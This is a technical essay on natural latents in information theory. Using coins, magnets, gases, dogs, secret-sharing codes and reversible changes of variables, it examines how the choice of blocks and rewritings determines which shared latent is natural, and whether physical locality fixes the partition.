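The last two rows use the fact that if one coin has probability p after a block is observed and the other has 1 − p, the remaining uncertainty is at most 2√(p(1 − p)) bits. Averaging this bound over the possible results of k flips gives (2√(0.3 × 0.7))ᵏ, or about 0.9165ᵏ, so the error falls exponentially with the length of the block. For practical purposes, the coin is a natural latent of two batches of 500 flips. It is also a natural latent of twenty batches of 50, to within 0.013 bits.

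Every block must be large, even if the total number of flips is large. If we divide 1,000 flips into a block of 999 and a block of 1, the large block identifies the coin almost perfectly, but the single flip leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty about the coin. The single flip is no better as a latent, because the other 999 flips leave 0.881 bits of uncertainty about it. The remaining candidate, a constant, has no redundancy error and a mediation error of only 0.119 bits, but this is all the mutual information between the two blocks, so the constant explains none of their dependence. For three single flips, the constant has a mediation error of only 0.051 bits and again explains none of the dependence. An error in bits means little unless it is compared with the dependence the latent was supposed to explain, which is almost exactly 1 bit for two batches of 500.

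### When the bias can take any value

The two-coin bag is an easy case because a batch only has to distinguish two possibilities, whereas Carol's coin, from the first section, could have any bias from 0 to 1. The redundancy error of 0.058 bits that Wentworth and Lorell found for her median comes from coins close to fair. The range of such coins shrinks only as the inverse square root of the batch size, so halving the error would take batches of 4,000 flips.

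The median is nearly redundant, but it is not a natural latent. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information, because each locates the bias fairly precisely, and the median accounts for less than 1 of those bits. The bias accounts for all of them, but it is never quite redundant. Even in the looser sense, where each batch only has to carry as much information about the bias as both together, each falls short by about half a bit, because a second batch of the same length narrows the estimate by a factor of about √2. The shortfall is about the same for batches of a billion flips as for batches of a thousand, but it shrinks relative to the shared information, which grows by half a bit whenever the batches double in length.

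A numerical test in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* shows the same pattern. It uses 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. One measurement gives 2.14 bits less information about the quantity than all 24 do, while 23 give only 0.03 bits less. If we group the measurements into two blocks of 12, each block gives 0.49 bits less than all 24. This gap is much smaller than for a single measurement, but it is already near the half-bit limit, so more measurements would not reduce it. Rounding the quantity would make it easier to recover from one block, but the blocks would remain dependent through the digits that the rounding removed. The qualification "to reasonable precision" therefore matters when *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die as natural over two batches of 1,000 rolls.

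### A few large blocks or many small ones

The bias of a die is weakly redundant even when each of 1,000 rolls is a separate block, so weak redundancy doesn't seem to require grouping. Wentworth and Lorell still recommend grouping the rolls into two observables, the first 500 and the last 500, because their error bound grows with the number of observables.

The reason is that the errors add up. Suppose M mediates exactly, R is a function of the data, and rⱼ is the uncertainty about R that remains when block j is missing. Then

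H(R | M) ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

Let R be the majority result in 2,001 flips of Carol's coin, with one flip per block. A missing flip matters only if the other 2,000 are tied, in which case it decides the majority and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Since Carol considers every bias equally likely, every number of heads is equally likely, and the chance of a tie is 1 in 2,001. Each rⱼ is therefore 1/2,001 of a bit, and all 2,001 add up to 1 bit. The majority's entropy is also 1 bit, so the bound is uninformative. With two blocks of about 1,000 flips, each block leaves roughly 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the overall majority, and the bound is about 0.06 bits.

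The coin is the same in both calculations, but the second has a weaker requirement. The majority must be recoverable from half the flips, but need not be recoverable from smaller samples. This is usually enough for comparing two agents' latents. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* calls grouping variables into two or three chunks the usual trick for turning weak redundancy into strong redundancy, and notes that showing the latents match requires strong redundancy over only two or three variables.

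### Magnets, where distance matters too

Coin flips are correlated only through the coin's bias, so any large batch of flips can serve as a block. In a physical system, neighbouring parts usually interact directly. The standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of a large square grid of sites. Each site points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours.

When the tendency to align is weak, distant regions are nearly independent, and their natural latent is a constant. When it is strong enough, most of the grid aligns in one direction. Distant regions are then nearly independent given that direction, and it can be determined from any sufficiently large region, so it is the natural latent.

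Single sites fail both conditions. If 95% of the sites point in the consensus direction, one site leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about that direction. The sites are also not independent given the consensus direction, because the neighbours of a site that points the wrong way are more likely to point the wrong way too. This leftover dependence occurs all over the grid, so the total mediation error grows with the number of sites.

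Making the blocks larger fixes redundancy but only partly fixes mediation. If we cut the grid in half, each half reveals the consensus direction almost perfectly, but sites on opposite sides of the cut still influence each other. The longer the cut, the more dependence remains. Putting the black squares of a checkerboard in one block and the white squares in the other is much worse, because every site then has its nearest neighbours in the other block, even though the blocks are as large as before. For coin flips, by contrast, splitting the sequence into odd and even flips works just as well as splitting it into earlier and later halves.

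The remedy is to leave a gap between the regions and ignore the sites in it. The natural latent then covers only some of the data, because the sites in the gap belong to no block. Adding them to either region would bring back the border interactions.

When the tendency to align becomes strong enough, the natural latent changes from the constant to the consensus direction. Wentworth and Lorell treat a change in *which* variable is natural, rather than in that variable's value, as the defining feature of a phase change. They apply this idea to a gas that cools into a solid. Once the gas has solidified, pressure and temperature no longer capture everything that distant pieces share, because each piece of a rigid solid also reveals the position and orientation of the whole.

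### Gases across space and time

Each block of a gas at equilibrium must contain many molecules to give the temperature accurately, but it can still be tiny by everyday standards. The speeds of N molecules give the temperature with a relative error of about √(2/(3N)). This error is 82% for a single molecule and less than one part in a million for a trillion molecules, which in ordinary air fit in a cube about a thirtieth of a millimetre across. The blocks must also be far enough apart that molecules in different blocks do not directly affect one another.

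Temperature is the whole latent only if the other shared properties of the gas are already known. If the gas can expand, exchange heat and leak, distant chunks also share its pressure and density. For an ideal gas, any two of temperature, pressure and density determine the third, so any two serve equally well as the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell extend their theorem to two blocks with other material around and between them. For example, the complete history of all the molecules between two chunks might also make the chunks independent. If it does, it must determine their pressure and temperature.

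The two blocks can also be the complete state of the gas now and its complete state at some later moment. If the gas is isolated, collisions soon scramble everything about the earlier state except conserved quantities such as the total energy. The energy can be calculated from either state, so it is natural across the two times. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a separation of timescales in a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. After a suitable number of steps, one part of the state has almost certainly stayed the same, and the rest is nearly independent of how it started. The unchanged part is then natural over the first and last states.

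The interval has to be long enough for the details to disappear but short enough for the conserved part to stay nearly constant. A real container leaks heat, so its energy is a good latent over minutes but a poor one over weeks. A system with several timescales can have a different natural latent for each.

The natural latent of the same gas can also depend on whether we group the records by place or by time. Suppose we record two distant chunks at noon and again at midnight, and the surroundings reset the gas to an unrelated temperature in between. Assume also that the chunks have only their temperature in common. The four records behave approximately like the clerk's. Each one reveals the temperature at the time it was made. If each block holds the records from one time, the blocks share nothing and the natural latent is the constant, but if each block holds the records from one place,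 the natural latent is the pair of temperatures.

Wentworth and Lorell's example of two pistons makes a similar point without involving time. Two gas-filled pistons of the same radius push against each other until they balance. The gases then have the same pressure, but they may have different temperatures and densities. If the blocks are chunks of gas from a single piston, the natural latent is the pressure together with that piston's temperature. If each block is a whole piston, the latent is only the pressure. If each block contains a chunk from both pistons, the latent is the pressure and both temperatures. If the pistons exchange heat but do not push on each other, they share a temperature instead of a pressure. Larger chunks would make each of these latents more accurate, but the latents would still differ.

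### Dogs, singly and in groups

Suppose we already know which animals are dogs and want a latent for their general properties, such as how many legs they usually have. If each block is a single dog, redundancy fails, because any particular dog may have three legs. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use large random groups of perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as blocks. If 30% of all dogs have some trait, a random group of 1,000 gives that percentage to within about 1.4 points, and a group of 10,000 to within about 0.5.

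Each group must contain a mix of breeds as well as many dogs. Ten thousand poodles would be enough to describe poodles precisely, but not to estimate how common three-coloured coats are among dogs in general. Dividing the dogs by breed would therefore produce a different latent, if it produced one at all.

Very large groups bring back a problem with mediation. Littermates resemble each other in ways that the general properties of dogs do not explain, so a pair split between two groups leaves some dependence between them. Suppose there are 700 million dogs and each has five living littermates. The expected number of littermate pairs split between two random groups is about 0.007 for groups of 1,000 and 0.7 for groups of 10,000. If we divided all the dogs into two random halves, hundreds of millions of pairs would be split. Each half would give excellent estimates of the general properties,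 but the halves would also share a lot of family information that those properties do not capture. Leaving most of the dogs out of both groups reduces this dependence, much as leaving a gap between Ising regions reduces their direct interactions.

### Do different carvings agree?

In all these examples, somebody had to choose the blocks. Wentworth and Lorell say the exact choice matters little, because typically many ways of dividing a system give approximately the same natural latent. They make this claim for well-separated regions of a magnet or a gas and for random groups of dogs.

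With the 30% and 70% coins, the coin is a natural latent to within 0.013 bits for every partition whose blocks all contain at least 50 flips. Randomly assigning each of 1,000 flips to one of two blocks will almost certainly put far more than 50 in each block, so the coin is a natural latent to within the same error for nearly all two-block partitions.

The agreement holds only among partitions into a few large blocks, which are a tiny fraction of all possible partitions. A partition of 1,000 flips chosen uniformly at random typically has about 190 blocks averaging five flips each, and a block of five leaves 0.55 bits of uncertainty about the coin. This is not a serious objection if there is an independent reason to use large blocks, such as an observer who always sees many flips at once, but the number of possible partitions does not provide one.

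The argument for magnets and gases relies on dependence dying out with distance. By the rule for dropping observables, a strong natural latent for many distant regions is also the latent for any two of them, so moving the regions around makes little difference. Wentworth and Lorell expect this to hold in general but do not calculate the size of the errors. Their argument for dogs is also informal and relies on most dogs being nearly independent of most others, which is plausible for modest random groups.

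The argument is weakest near a magnet's critical point, where the magnet is about to settle into a consensus direction. As the magnet approaches that point, the distance over which sites influence one another grows without limit. If that distance is 1,000 sites, two regions 100 sites apart will tend to lie in the same patch of aligned sites, so they share information about the local direction. Two regions 10,000 sites apart share almost nothing, and their natural latent is the constant. Yet in an ordinary magnet, both pairs might count as well separated. At the critical point of an infinite grid, no gap is large compared with the range of the correlations.

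The pistons are a different kind of exception, because chunks from one piston and chunks from both give different latents even when both latents are as accurate as one likes. "Many carvings agree" is therefore best read as a claim about carvings of one kind, such as distant regions within a single body of gas.

### Recognising a dog from its atoms

In the dog-group example, each block contained whole dogs. One might also want "this is a dog" to be a latent over the parts of a single animal. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, objects that it cannot be a latent over individual atoms, because one atom is not enough to tell that it belongs to a dog. A carbon atom in a given state could just as well be part of a cat or an elephant. But identifying a dog doesn't require all its atoms, since a head, a paw or a strand of DNA is enough.

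A suitable condition would have to lie between strong and weak redundancy, and Wentworth has suggested one. If one can recognise the dog from most random subsets containing 2% of its atoms, then perhaps the atoms are related in some simple way once one knows it is a dog, with an error that shrinks as the required percentage falls. Coin flips behave like this. Each flip is weak evidence about the coin, the evidence accumulates, and the flips are independent given the coin.

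Wentworth also saw why the simple version fails. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. We can hide a secret bit in two records by making the first a random bit and the second the XOR of that bit and the secret. The two records together determine the secret, but neither gives any information about it alone. This idea can be extended so that any 2% of the records reveal the secret and any smaller set reveals nothing. We therefore can't infer how individual records behave from the fact that small subsets are enough to recover the secret.

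Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, which Ruthenis mentions in a related context, is a code of this type. To share a secret among 1,000 people so that any two can recover it, a dealer draws a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at the secret value, then gives each person a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point is compatible with every possible secret. To require 20 people, or 2% of the total, the dealer uses a curve with enough free coefficients that it takes 20 points to determine it. Doing the arithmetic over a finite set of numbers ensures that 19 points reveal nothing about the secret.

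Such a code also violates mediation badly. Once the secret is known, any 19 shares determine the other 981. Each share needs about 10 bits, so the mediation error is roughly 9,810 bits, even though any 2% of the shares recover the secret perfectly.

Limiting the size of the individual variables does not make the simple version of Wentworth's proposal work. He hoped a limit might rule these codes out because he thought they needed variables with exponentially large entropy, but Shamir's scheme needs only 10 bits per record for 1,000 records. If recovery only has to work for *most* subsets, as in his proposal, one bit per record is enough. For example, suppose there are ten hidden random bits, one of which is the secret, and each of 1,000 records is the XOR of a random selection of them. More than 99.9% of the time, 20 randomly chosen records determine all ten hidden bits, while almost every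 record on its own reveals nothing about the secret. Given the secret, the records still have a mediation error of about 990 bits.

One could instead require mediation separately, so that the latent must make all the atoms independent. If such a latent can also be recovered from most random 2% subsets of the atoms, it is natural over two random halves of them, and the usual uniqueness theorem applies. But "this is a dog" does not come close to making a dog's atoms independent. Neighbouring atoms are bound together, and even distant parts of the body are correlated through the animal's breed, sex, size and genome. A latent that accounted for all this would describe one particular dog in great detail, and "dog" would be only a small part of it.

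Which atoms make up the 2% also matters, so a percentage alone doesn't determine how much a sample reveals. Ruthenis notes that a connected piece of tissue containing a strand of DNA would identify the animal with far fewer atoms than a scattered sample would. A connected piece of the same size from inside the stomach might reveal much less. For other objects, a scattered sample could be better. In a tiny machine, the position of one arm might be compatible with several activities, while a few atoms from different parts could together show which one is happening.

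Ruthenis proposes defining "dog" over blocks such as a DNA sequence, the shape of the skull or the sound of a bark, rather than directly over atoms. Each of these features depends on many atoms and is enough to identify the animal. A DNA sequence would in turn be a latent over smaller parts, and so on down. However, a dog's head identifies a dog only if one already knows that the object is an ordinary animal, since the head could also belong to a statue. The proposal also needs a way to find the right features. Ruthenis's basic procedure examines every subset of the starting variables, and a thousand atoms already have more than 10³⁰⁰ subsets. Ruthenis acknowledges that any practical version would need a shortcut for deciding which groupings to try.

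## Rewriting the variables: relabelling, blurring and mixing

The examples so far changed only how the measurements were grouped into blocks. An observer can also rewrite the measurements themselves. Recoding a block means writing its state in an equivalent form, such as Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Blurring a block means discarding some of its detail, for example by rounding the temperature to the nearest degree. Mixing blocks means replacing the old variables with new ones that depend on several blocks, such as the average of two thermometer readings and the difference between them. Recoding never affects a natural latent, blurring affects it in limited ways, and mixing can turn it into almost anything.

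### Recoding within a block

Redundancy depends on how much uncertainty each block leaves about Λ, and mediation depends on how much information the blocks share once Λ is known. Reversibly relabelling the values within each block changes neither quantity, so both errors stay the same and an approximate natural latent remains just as good.

For variables with finitely many values this is obvious, because recoding only moves the probabilities to new labels. Continuous variables need a short argument, given in *Estimating Mutual Information*, because recoding stretches some parts of a scale and squeezes others, which changes the probability densities. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two variables' joint density to the product of their separate densities. Recoding X₁ multiplies both parts of the ratio by the same stretching factor, so the factor cancels, and the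 same holds for X₂. Repeating the calculation for each value of Λ covers mediation. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, prove a version in which the recoding can even add dimensions, such as by winding a line of values into a spiral on a plane.

Recoding can still make a latent harder to find. Czyż and colleagues compared nine methods of estimating mutual information from samples of 10,000 points, and found that the estimates could change under recodings that leave the true value unchanged. Chan, Lang and Jenner point to a more extreme case, a one-way permutation, a reversible function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. If somebody scrambled one block with such a function, nobody could in practice read the old latent from that block, but the latent would still be natural because the definition ignores how much work it takes to extract information.

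### Blurring a block

Let g(X₁) be a blurred version of X₁. Processing a variable cannot increase the information it shares with another variable, so

I(g(X₁); X₂ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

Blurring therefore never makes mediation worse, but it can make redundancy worse, because it may discard the detail that revealed Λ. The same is true of random noise in a measurement, as long as the noise is unrelated to the other blocks. All instruments and senses blur to some extent.

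Blurring can reduce the mediation error, so it can also create an exact natural latent. Let X₁ = (A, U) and X₂ = (A, V), where A is a fair bit and U and V are fair bits, jointly independent of A, that agree 90% of the time. Each block determines A. Once A is known, the blocks still share the mutual information of U and V, which is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. All four combinations of U and V can occur, so A is the whole common part of the two blocks, and they have no exact natural latent. If we discard U and V, both blocks become A, and A is an exact natural latent. Discarding either one is enough, because one block is then just A and shares no further information with the other once A is known.

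Before the blurring, the pair (A, U) is also a reasonable choice of latent. A has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, while (A, U) mediates exactly but has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, the uncertainty that X₂ leaves about it. The two latents differ by one bit, which is the most the theorem about mediators allows, since the two errors add up to 1 bit. Discarding U removes both this alternative and A's mediation error.

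The dealer's second game from the first section works the same way. If either player writes down only the colour, the slight dependence that remained between the two cards disappears, and colour becomes an exact natural latent. Ignoring the sites near the border between two regions of a magnet is also a kind of blurring, but it only reduces the leftover dependence.

With two blocks, we can make any exactly redundant feature natural by reducing one block to that feature. Suppose both blocks contain the independent bits A and B, so that the natural latent is (A, B). If we discard B from the first block, the natural latent becomes A, and if we discard A instead, it becomes B. The observer can choose the latent by choosing what to ignore, but only from features that the blocks already shared. We can read from each original block anything we can read from its blurred version, so if the original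 blocks had a natural latent, it determines any natural latent of the blurred blocks.

Blurring can also leave no exact natural latent. Suppose two people see the same card, which is equally likely to show 1, 2 or 3. The number is a natural latent over their two observations. Then the first person records only whether the card is a 1, and the second only whether it is a 3. The records are dependent because they cannot both be "yes", and their mutual information is about 0.25 bits. But "no" in either record is compatible with both answers in the other, so the only feature the records have in common is a constant, which cannot mediate their dependence. If both people had recorded whether the card was a 1, that answer would have been an exact natural latent.

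### Two particles on the same side of the origin

Mixing across blocks is much less restricted. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are always both to the right of the origin or both to the left, so the position of either particle reveals which side they are on. The particles can be described equally well by their centre of mass and their separation, the second position minus the first. These two numbers determine both positions, so the change loses nothing. Yet Chan, Lang and Jenner say the redundant information is now gone. They see no clear reason to call either description right, and physicists often use both.

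We need a full distribution to work out the effect on a natural latent. Suppose the particles have equal masses, and their positions (X₁, X₂) are equally likely to fall anywhere in two unit squares, one where both positions are between 0 and 1 and one where both are between −1 and 0. Given which side of 0 the particles are on, their positions are independent, and each position reveals the side. The side is therefore an exact natural latent, and it accounts for all the information the positions share, which is 1 bit.

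If the two blocks are instead the centre and the separation, the centre still reveals the side, but the separation gives no information about it because its distribution is the same on both sides. The new variables have no other feature in common either. When the separation is close to 0, the centre can be almost anywhere between −1 and 1. Any feature that can be computed from either variable alone must therefore have the same value for all those centres, so it is constant.

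The new variables are still dependent. If the centre is at 0.5, the separation can be anything from −1 to 1, but if the centre is at 0.9, the separation must be between −0.2 and 0.2. To measure this dependence, we replace the centre with the sum X₁ + X₂, which carries the same information. A point distributed uniformly over a region has a differential entropy equal to the base-2 logarithm of the region's area. In terms of the sum and the separation, the two squares cover an area of 4, so the pair has an entropy of 2 bits. The separation alone has an entropy of ½ log₂ e, or about 0.721 bits, and the sum has 1 bit more because it also determines the side. The separate entropies add up to 2.443 bits, so the sum and the separation share 0.443 bits.

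The constant latent does not mediate between the centre and the separation, and no other latent is exactly redundant, so the two have no exact natural latent. Knowing the side doesn't reduce their 0.443 bits of mutual information, because those bits come from the shape of the squares.

This breaks the guarantee about translation. Suppose Alice uses the two positions as her observables and the side as her latent, while Bob uses the centre and the separation as his observables. Bob may choose the separation as his latent, because any observable mediates between itself and another. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every arrangement of the particles, and Alice's latent is exactly natural over her observables, but Bob's latent carries no information about the side.

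Under a different distribution, the other description has an exact natural latent. Suppose the centre is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2 or from −2 to −1, and the separation is independently equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The particles are again always on the same side. Because the centre and the separation are independent, their natural latent is the constant. The two positions share 1.443 bits, of which the side explains only 1, and they have no exact natural latent.

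### Sums and differences of normal variables

Mixing can also remove a lot of shared information. Let X₁ and X₂ be standard normal (Gaussian) variables with a correlation of 0.99, such as two good measurements of the same quantity. Czyż and colleagues give the information that such variables share as −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits for a correlation of ρ, which is 2.83 bits here. Every combination of values is possible, so nothing except a constant is exactly redundant, and the pair has no exact natural latent. X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂ are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent over the sum and the difference.

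The rewriting removes nothing from the data. If we divide the sum and the difference by √2, the change of variables is a rotation, which leaves the joint entropy the same. But the variances change from 1 and 1 to 1.99 and 0.01. The regularity that used to appear as agreement between two widely spread variables now appears as the narrow spread of one of the new variables. Recording the new variables separately, to the same precision as the old ones, takes 2.83 fewer bits in total.

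Sums and differences do not work this well for most distributions. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) restates a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is normal. Inside each of the two unit squares, the particles' positions are independent and uniform, not normal, so their sum and difference must be dependent.

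### Making continuous variables independent

A more flexible rewriting works for any continuous joint distribution. Rosenblatt (1952), in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, describes it for any number of variables. With two variables, it replaces X₁ and X₂ by

Z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), Z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ are the observed values. Z₁ is the percentile of the first value, written as a number from 0 to 1. Z₂ is the percentile of the second value among cases with that same first value. Whatever the first value is, the second percentile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so Z₁ gives no information about Z₂. With more variables, one continues in the same way, and computes each percentile among cases that match on all the earlier variables.

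To undo the transformation, one uses Z₁ to find x₁, then finds the value at percentile Z₂ in the distribution of X₂ given x₁. The transformation requires the variables to have a joint density, which rules out single values with positive probability and exact relations such as X₂ = X₁. Each percentile then rises with its variable without jumps and is uniformly distributed. It may stay level across a gap where no data fall, but one can still recover the data with probability 1. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) states the stricter condition that the percentiles never stay level, which gives each step a unique inverse.

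For the particles in the two unit squares, the transformation leaves X₁ unchanged apart from a recoding. It also leaves X₂ unchanged if the particles are on the right, but adds 1 to it if they are on the left. The result is the second particle's distance from the left-hand end of its unit interval. This distance is independent of X₁, so the natural latent is a constant. The side is now recorded only in the first variable, which is therefore needed to recover the second particle's position.

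Discrete data cannot always be rewritten in this way, except trivially, by putting all the data in one variable and leaving the other constant. For example, three equally likely outcomes cannot be described by two independent variables that both vary, because such variables would have at least four combinations. The trivial rewriting can still destroy a latent. The clerk's first two records always match and have A as their natural latent. If the clerk replaces the second record with a note of whether it matches the first, the note is always "yes", and the natural latent becomes a constant.

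Even for continuous data, the independent variables are not unique. The k original variables can be taken in k! orders, and each order gives its own transformation. Rosenblatt wanted to use the method to test whether data fit a proposed distribution. He acknowledged the suspicion that an experimenter might try every order and report the most convenient result, but replied that the same can happen wherever several tests are available.

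The same lack of uniqueness is a central problem in nonlinear independent component analysis, which aims to recover independent sources, such as the voices of several speakers, from observations that mix them in some unknown but reversible way. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the difficulty to a construction by Darmois that uses the same conditional percentiles. The construction leaves the first variable in the order intact, which, as *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes, has the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as an independent component. One can also mix the data in almost any reversible way before applying the construction, so the first variable need not be an observed one.

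*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to generate alternatives, which is to convert independent variables into standard normal ones, rotate them by any angle, and convert them back. The new variables are again independent and have the same distributions as before, but each is usually a mixture of the old ones. The paper also points out that Darmois's construction produces independent components even when the true sources were dependent. Being able to rewrite data as independent variables is therefore not evidence that the world contains matching independent sources.

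Reversing the transformation turns independent variables into dependent ones. *Transport for Conditional Sampling* (Baptista, Bloem-Reddy and Hosseini, 2026) reviews a general version, the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, which converts one continuous distribution into another, variable by variable. *A friendly introduction to triangular transport* (Ramgraber, Sharp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of turning 400-by-400-pixel images of random noise into images of cats. A reversible map of this kind would also turn the cats back into noise. The colour of a cat's fur may be redundant across patches of its picture, just as Wentworth and Lorell say one can tell a bike's colour from any small patch of its picture. In the noise image, all the pixels are independent, so the only natural latent over them is the constant.

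### Choosing the latent first

Rewriting the variables can easily create a latent. Suppose A, B and C are independent fair bits, with A and B in one block and C in the other. The natural latent is then the constant. Copying A into the second block changes the blocks to (A, B) and (A, C), and their natural latent is A. The joint entropy is still 3 bits, and one can recover the old blocks exactly. Copying B instead of A would make B the natural latent, and adding a bit that records whether A and B are equal would make that bit the natural latent.

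This trick works for any feature L of any data. If one block contains all the data and the other contains a copy of L, then each block determines L, and L fully determines the second block. L is therefore an exact natural latent.

One might object that this is cheating, because the second block only repeats part of the first. For continuous data, however, we can get the same result without adding any variables. Let X₁, …, Xₙ have a joint density, and let L be any feature of the data whose possible values are whole numbers, each with positive probability. For each value of L, apply Rosenblatt's transformation to the distribution of the data given that value. This gives n variables Z₁, …, Zₙ that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 whatever L is. Then let

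Yⱼ = L + Zⱼ for every j.

The whole-number part of each Yⱼ is L, so every new variable determines L. The fractional parts are independent given L, so L mediates between the new variables. L is therefore an exact natural latent over Y₁, …, Yₙ, even if no original variable revealed anything about it on its own. We can recover the original data by reading L from any Yⱼ and undoing the transformation for that value.

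For example, the particles in the two unit squares are less than 0.293 apart exactly half the time. Let L be 1 when they are that close and 0 otherwise. The construction produces two new variables whose exact natural latent is L. The table compares four descriptions of the same particles, with the same joint distribution of positions.

| The two variables | Information they share | Exact natural latent |
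|---|---|---|
| Positions of the two particles | 1 bit | side of the origin |
| Centre of mass and separation | 0.443 bits | none |
| First position, and the second particle's place within its unit interval | 0 bits | constant |
| Y₁ and Y₂, built from closeness | 1 bit | whether the particles are less than 0.293 apart |

If every reversible rewriting is allowed, the distribution of the data does not determine which latent is natural. Depending on the rewriting, it can be the constant, the side, or the closeness of the particles, and neither mediation nor redundancy gives a reason to prefer one rewriting to another.

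Y₁ and Y₂ are contrived, and nobody would think of measuring them. But banning contrived variables would not settle the original example, because the centre of mass and the separation are simple, familiar quantities. They are also weighted sums of the positions, so allowing only linear changes of variables would not settle it either. That restriction does help in independent component analysis. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that if the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed, one can recover the sources up to their order and scale. However, their result assumes that independent sources exist, and the two positions are not independent.

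Limiting which blocks can mix has a clearer effect, at least when there are three or more. Suppose Λ is a strong natural latent over several blocks, and we mix two of them, Y and Z, into Y′ and Z′ and leave the rest unchanged. The merged block (Y′, Z′) is a recoding of (Y, Z), so Λ is natural over it and the remaining blocks. Any strong natural latent over the new blocks would remain one after Y′ and Z′ were merged, so it would have to be equivalent to Λ. This kind of mixing may therefore destroy a strong natural latent, but it cannot replace it with a different one.

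Suppose that a third particle is always on the same side as the other two, and that all three positions are independent given the side. If we replace the first two positions with their centre and separation, the three blocks have no strong natural latent, because the separation does not reveal the side. But if we put the centre and separation in one block and the third position in the other, the side is a natural latent again.

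The same protection applies whenever there are at least two separate groups of blocks and mixing stays within each group. With only two particles, one per block, changing to centre and separation mixes all the data, so there is no protection. Wentworth replies that physics rules out this kind of mixing, which would add a restriction that the joint distribution does not contain.

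## Whether physical locality fixes the partition

Wentworth's reason for ruling out most mixing across blocks is that what happens in one place directly affects only what is nearby.

### The argument from locality

Wentworth made this argument in a 2023 reply to Chan, Lang and Jenner, and added to it in a comment on a later post by Wentworth and Lorell. It can be put in five steps:

1. Physical influences are local, so the preferred variables are small patches of spacetime, which Wentworth calls "voxels" after the three-dimensional pixels of a medical scan. It makes no sense to use variables that jumble together the states of five widely separated patches.
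2. Locality does not say how to describe the inside of a patch, but this makes no difference to a natural latent.
3. An agent's sensors and actuators (the parts with which it acts) are localized too, so the world forces some of this division on the agent.
4. Agents can still use larger or smaller patches, and can make them longer in some directions or places than in others. Reasonable choices give approximately the same latents.
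5. Different agents therefore end up with partitions that are similar enough for their latents to match.

The claim about the inside of a patch holds because, if each patch is a block, redescribing its state is a recoding, which leaves both errors unchanged. What a localized sensor can detect is a separate question. The claims that locality picks out the patches and that their size and shape hardly matter still need to be examined.

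### Local changes that add up

Erik Jenner, one of the three critics, was not convinced that every reasonable change of variables stays within small neighbourhoods. Physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. Every displacement depends on the positions of all the particles, however far apart they are. As the two-particle example showed, such a change of variables can remove a natural latent.

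Wentworth could reply that people compute a centre of mass from local measurements rather than starting with it. In a rigid body, the centre of mass may even be part of the latent, because one can work out where the whole body is from any piece of it. I find this reply persuasive, but it relies on how people get their data, not on the laws of physics, which hold equally well in both descriptions.

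Jenner also pointed out that many local changes, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a change that involves many variables. Suppose a row has 100 sites that each point up or down. The first is equally likely to point either way, and each later site independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pointing the opposite way from the site on its left. The whole row points the same way 99% of the time. If we cut the row in half, the direction of the 50th site is an excellent natural latent, because the two halves are independent given that direction, and the second half leaves only 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about it.

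We now start at the right-hand end and replace each site's direction with a note of whether it agrees with its left-hand neighbour's. Every step is reversible and involves only two adjacent sites. After 99 steps, we have the direction of the first site and 99 notes. These 100 variables are independent, so the natural latent over any two blocks of them is constant. We now need the first direction and every note to find the direction of the last site.

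Causal locality does not exclude the notes either. If heat flips a single site, one variable changes in the original description, and at most two adjacent variables change in the new one. A stricter rule, which fixes the boundaries of the patches and forbids all mixing across them, does preserve the latent. In a row of ten patches of ten sites, only nine of the notes compare sites in different patches. If those nine sites keep their original directions, we can still infer the direction of the row from any patch to a good approximation. The rule works wherever we put the boundaries, but it does not follow from the claim that influences are local.

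Jenner's last worry was about an older definition of shared information, which Wentworth based on resampling. One repeatedly redraws a variable from its distribution given all the others, and the shared information is whatever survives. Wentworth suggested redrawing a small set of variables at a time, so that a detail shared by only two tightly linked variables would not count. He argued that local changes would then be harmless, but Jenner thought a change involving fewer variables than one redraws at a time could still matter.

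For example, suppose four variables are copies of a bit A, and we redraw three at a time. The variable we don't redraw always preserves A. If we replace the fourth variable with a record of whether it matches the third, only three variables still contain A, and redrawing those three loses it. With infinitely many copies, we could make the same change to every pair and still have infinitely many copies of A left, so redrawing a finite set would never erase A. Jenner wanted a theory that also handles finite systems.

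### Patches of different sizes and shapes

Wentworth has proved a theorem that covers many choices of patch at once. *The Lightcone Theorem* concerns variables in a network where each one depends directly only on its neighbours, as in the magnet. The process starts with a complete state X₀ drawn from the system's distribution, then redraws variables for T rounds given the current values of their neighbours. Any sets of variables in the final state that are at least 2T links apart are exactly independent given X₀. Influence travels at most one link per round, so no event during the redrawing can affect two sets that far apart.

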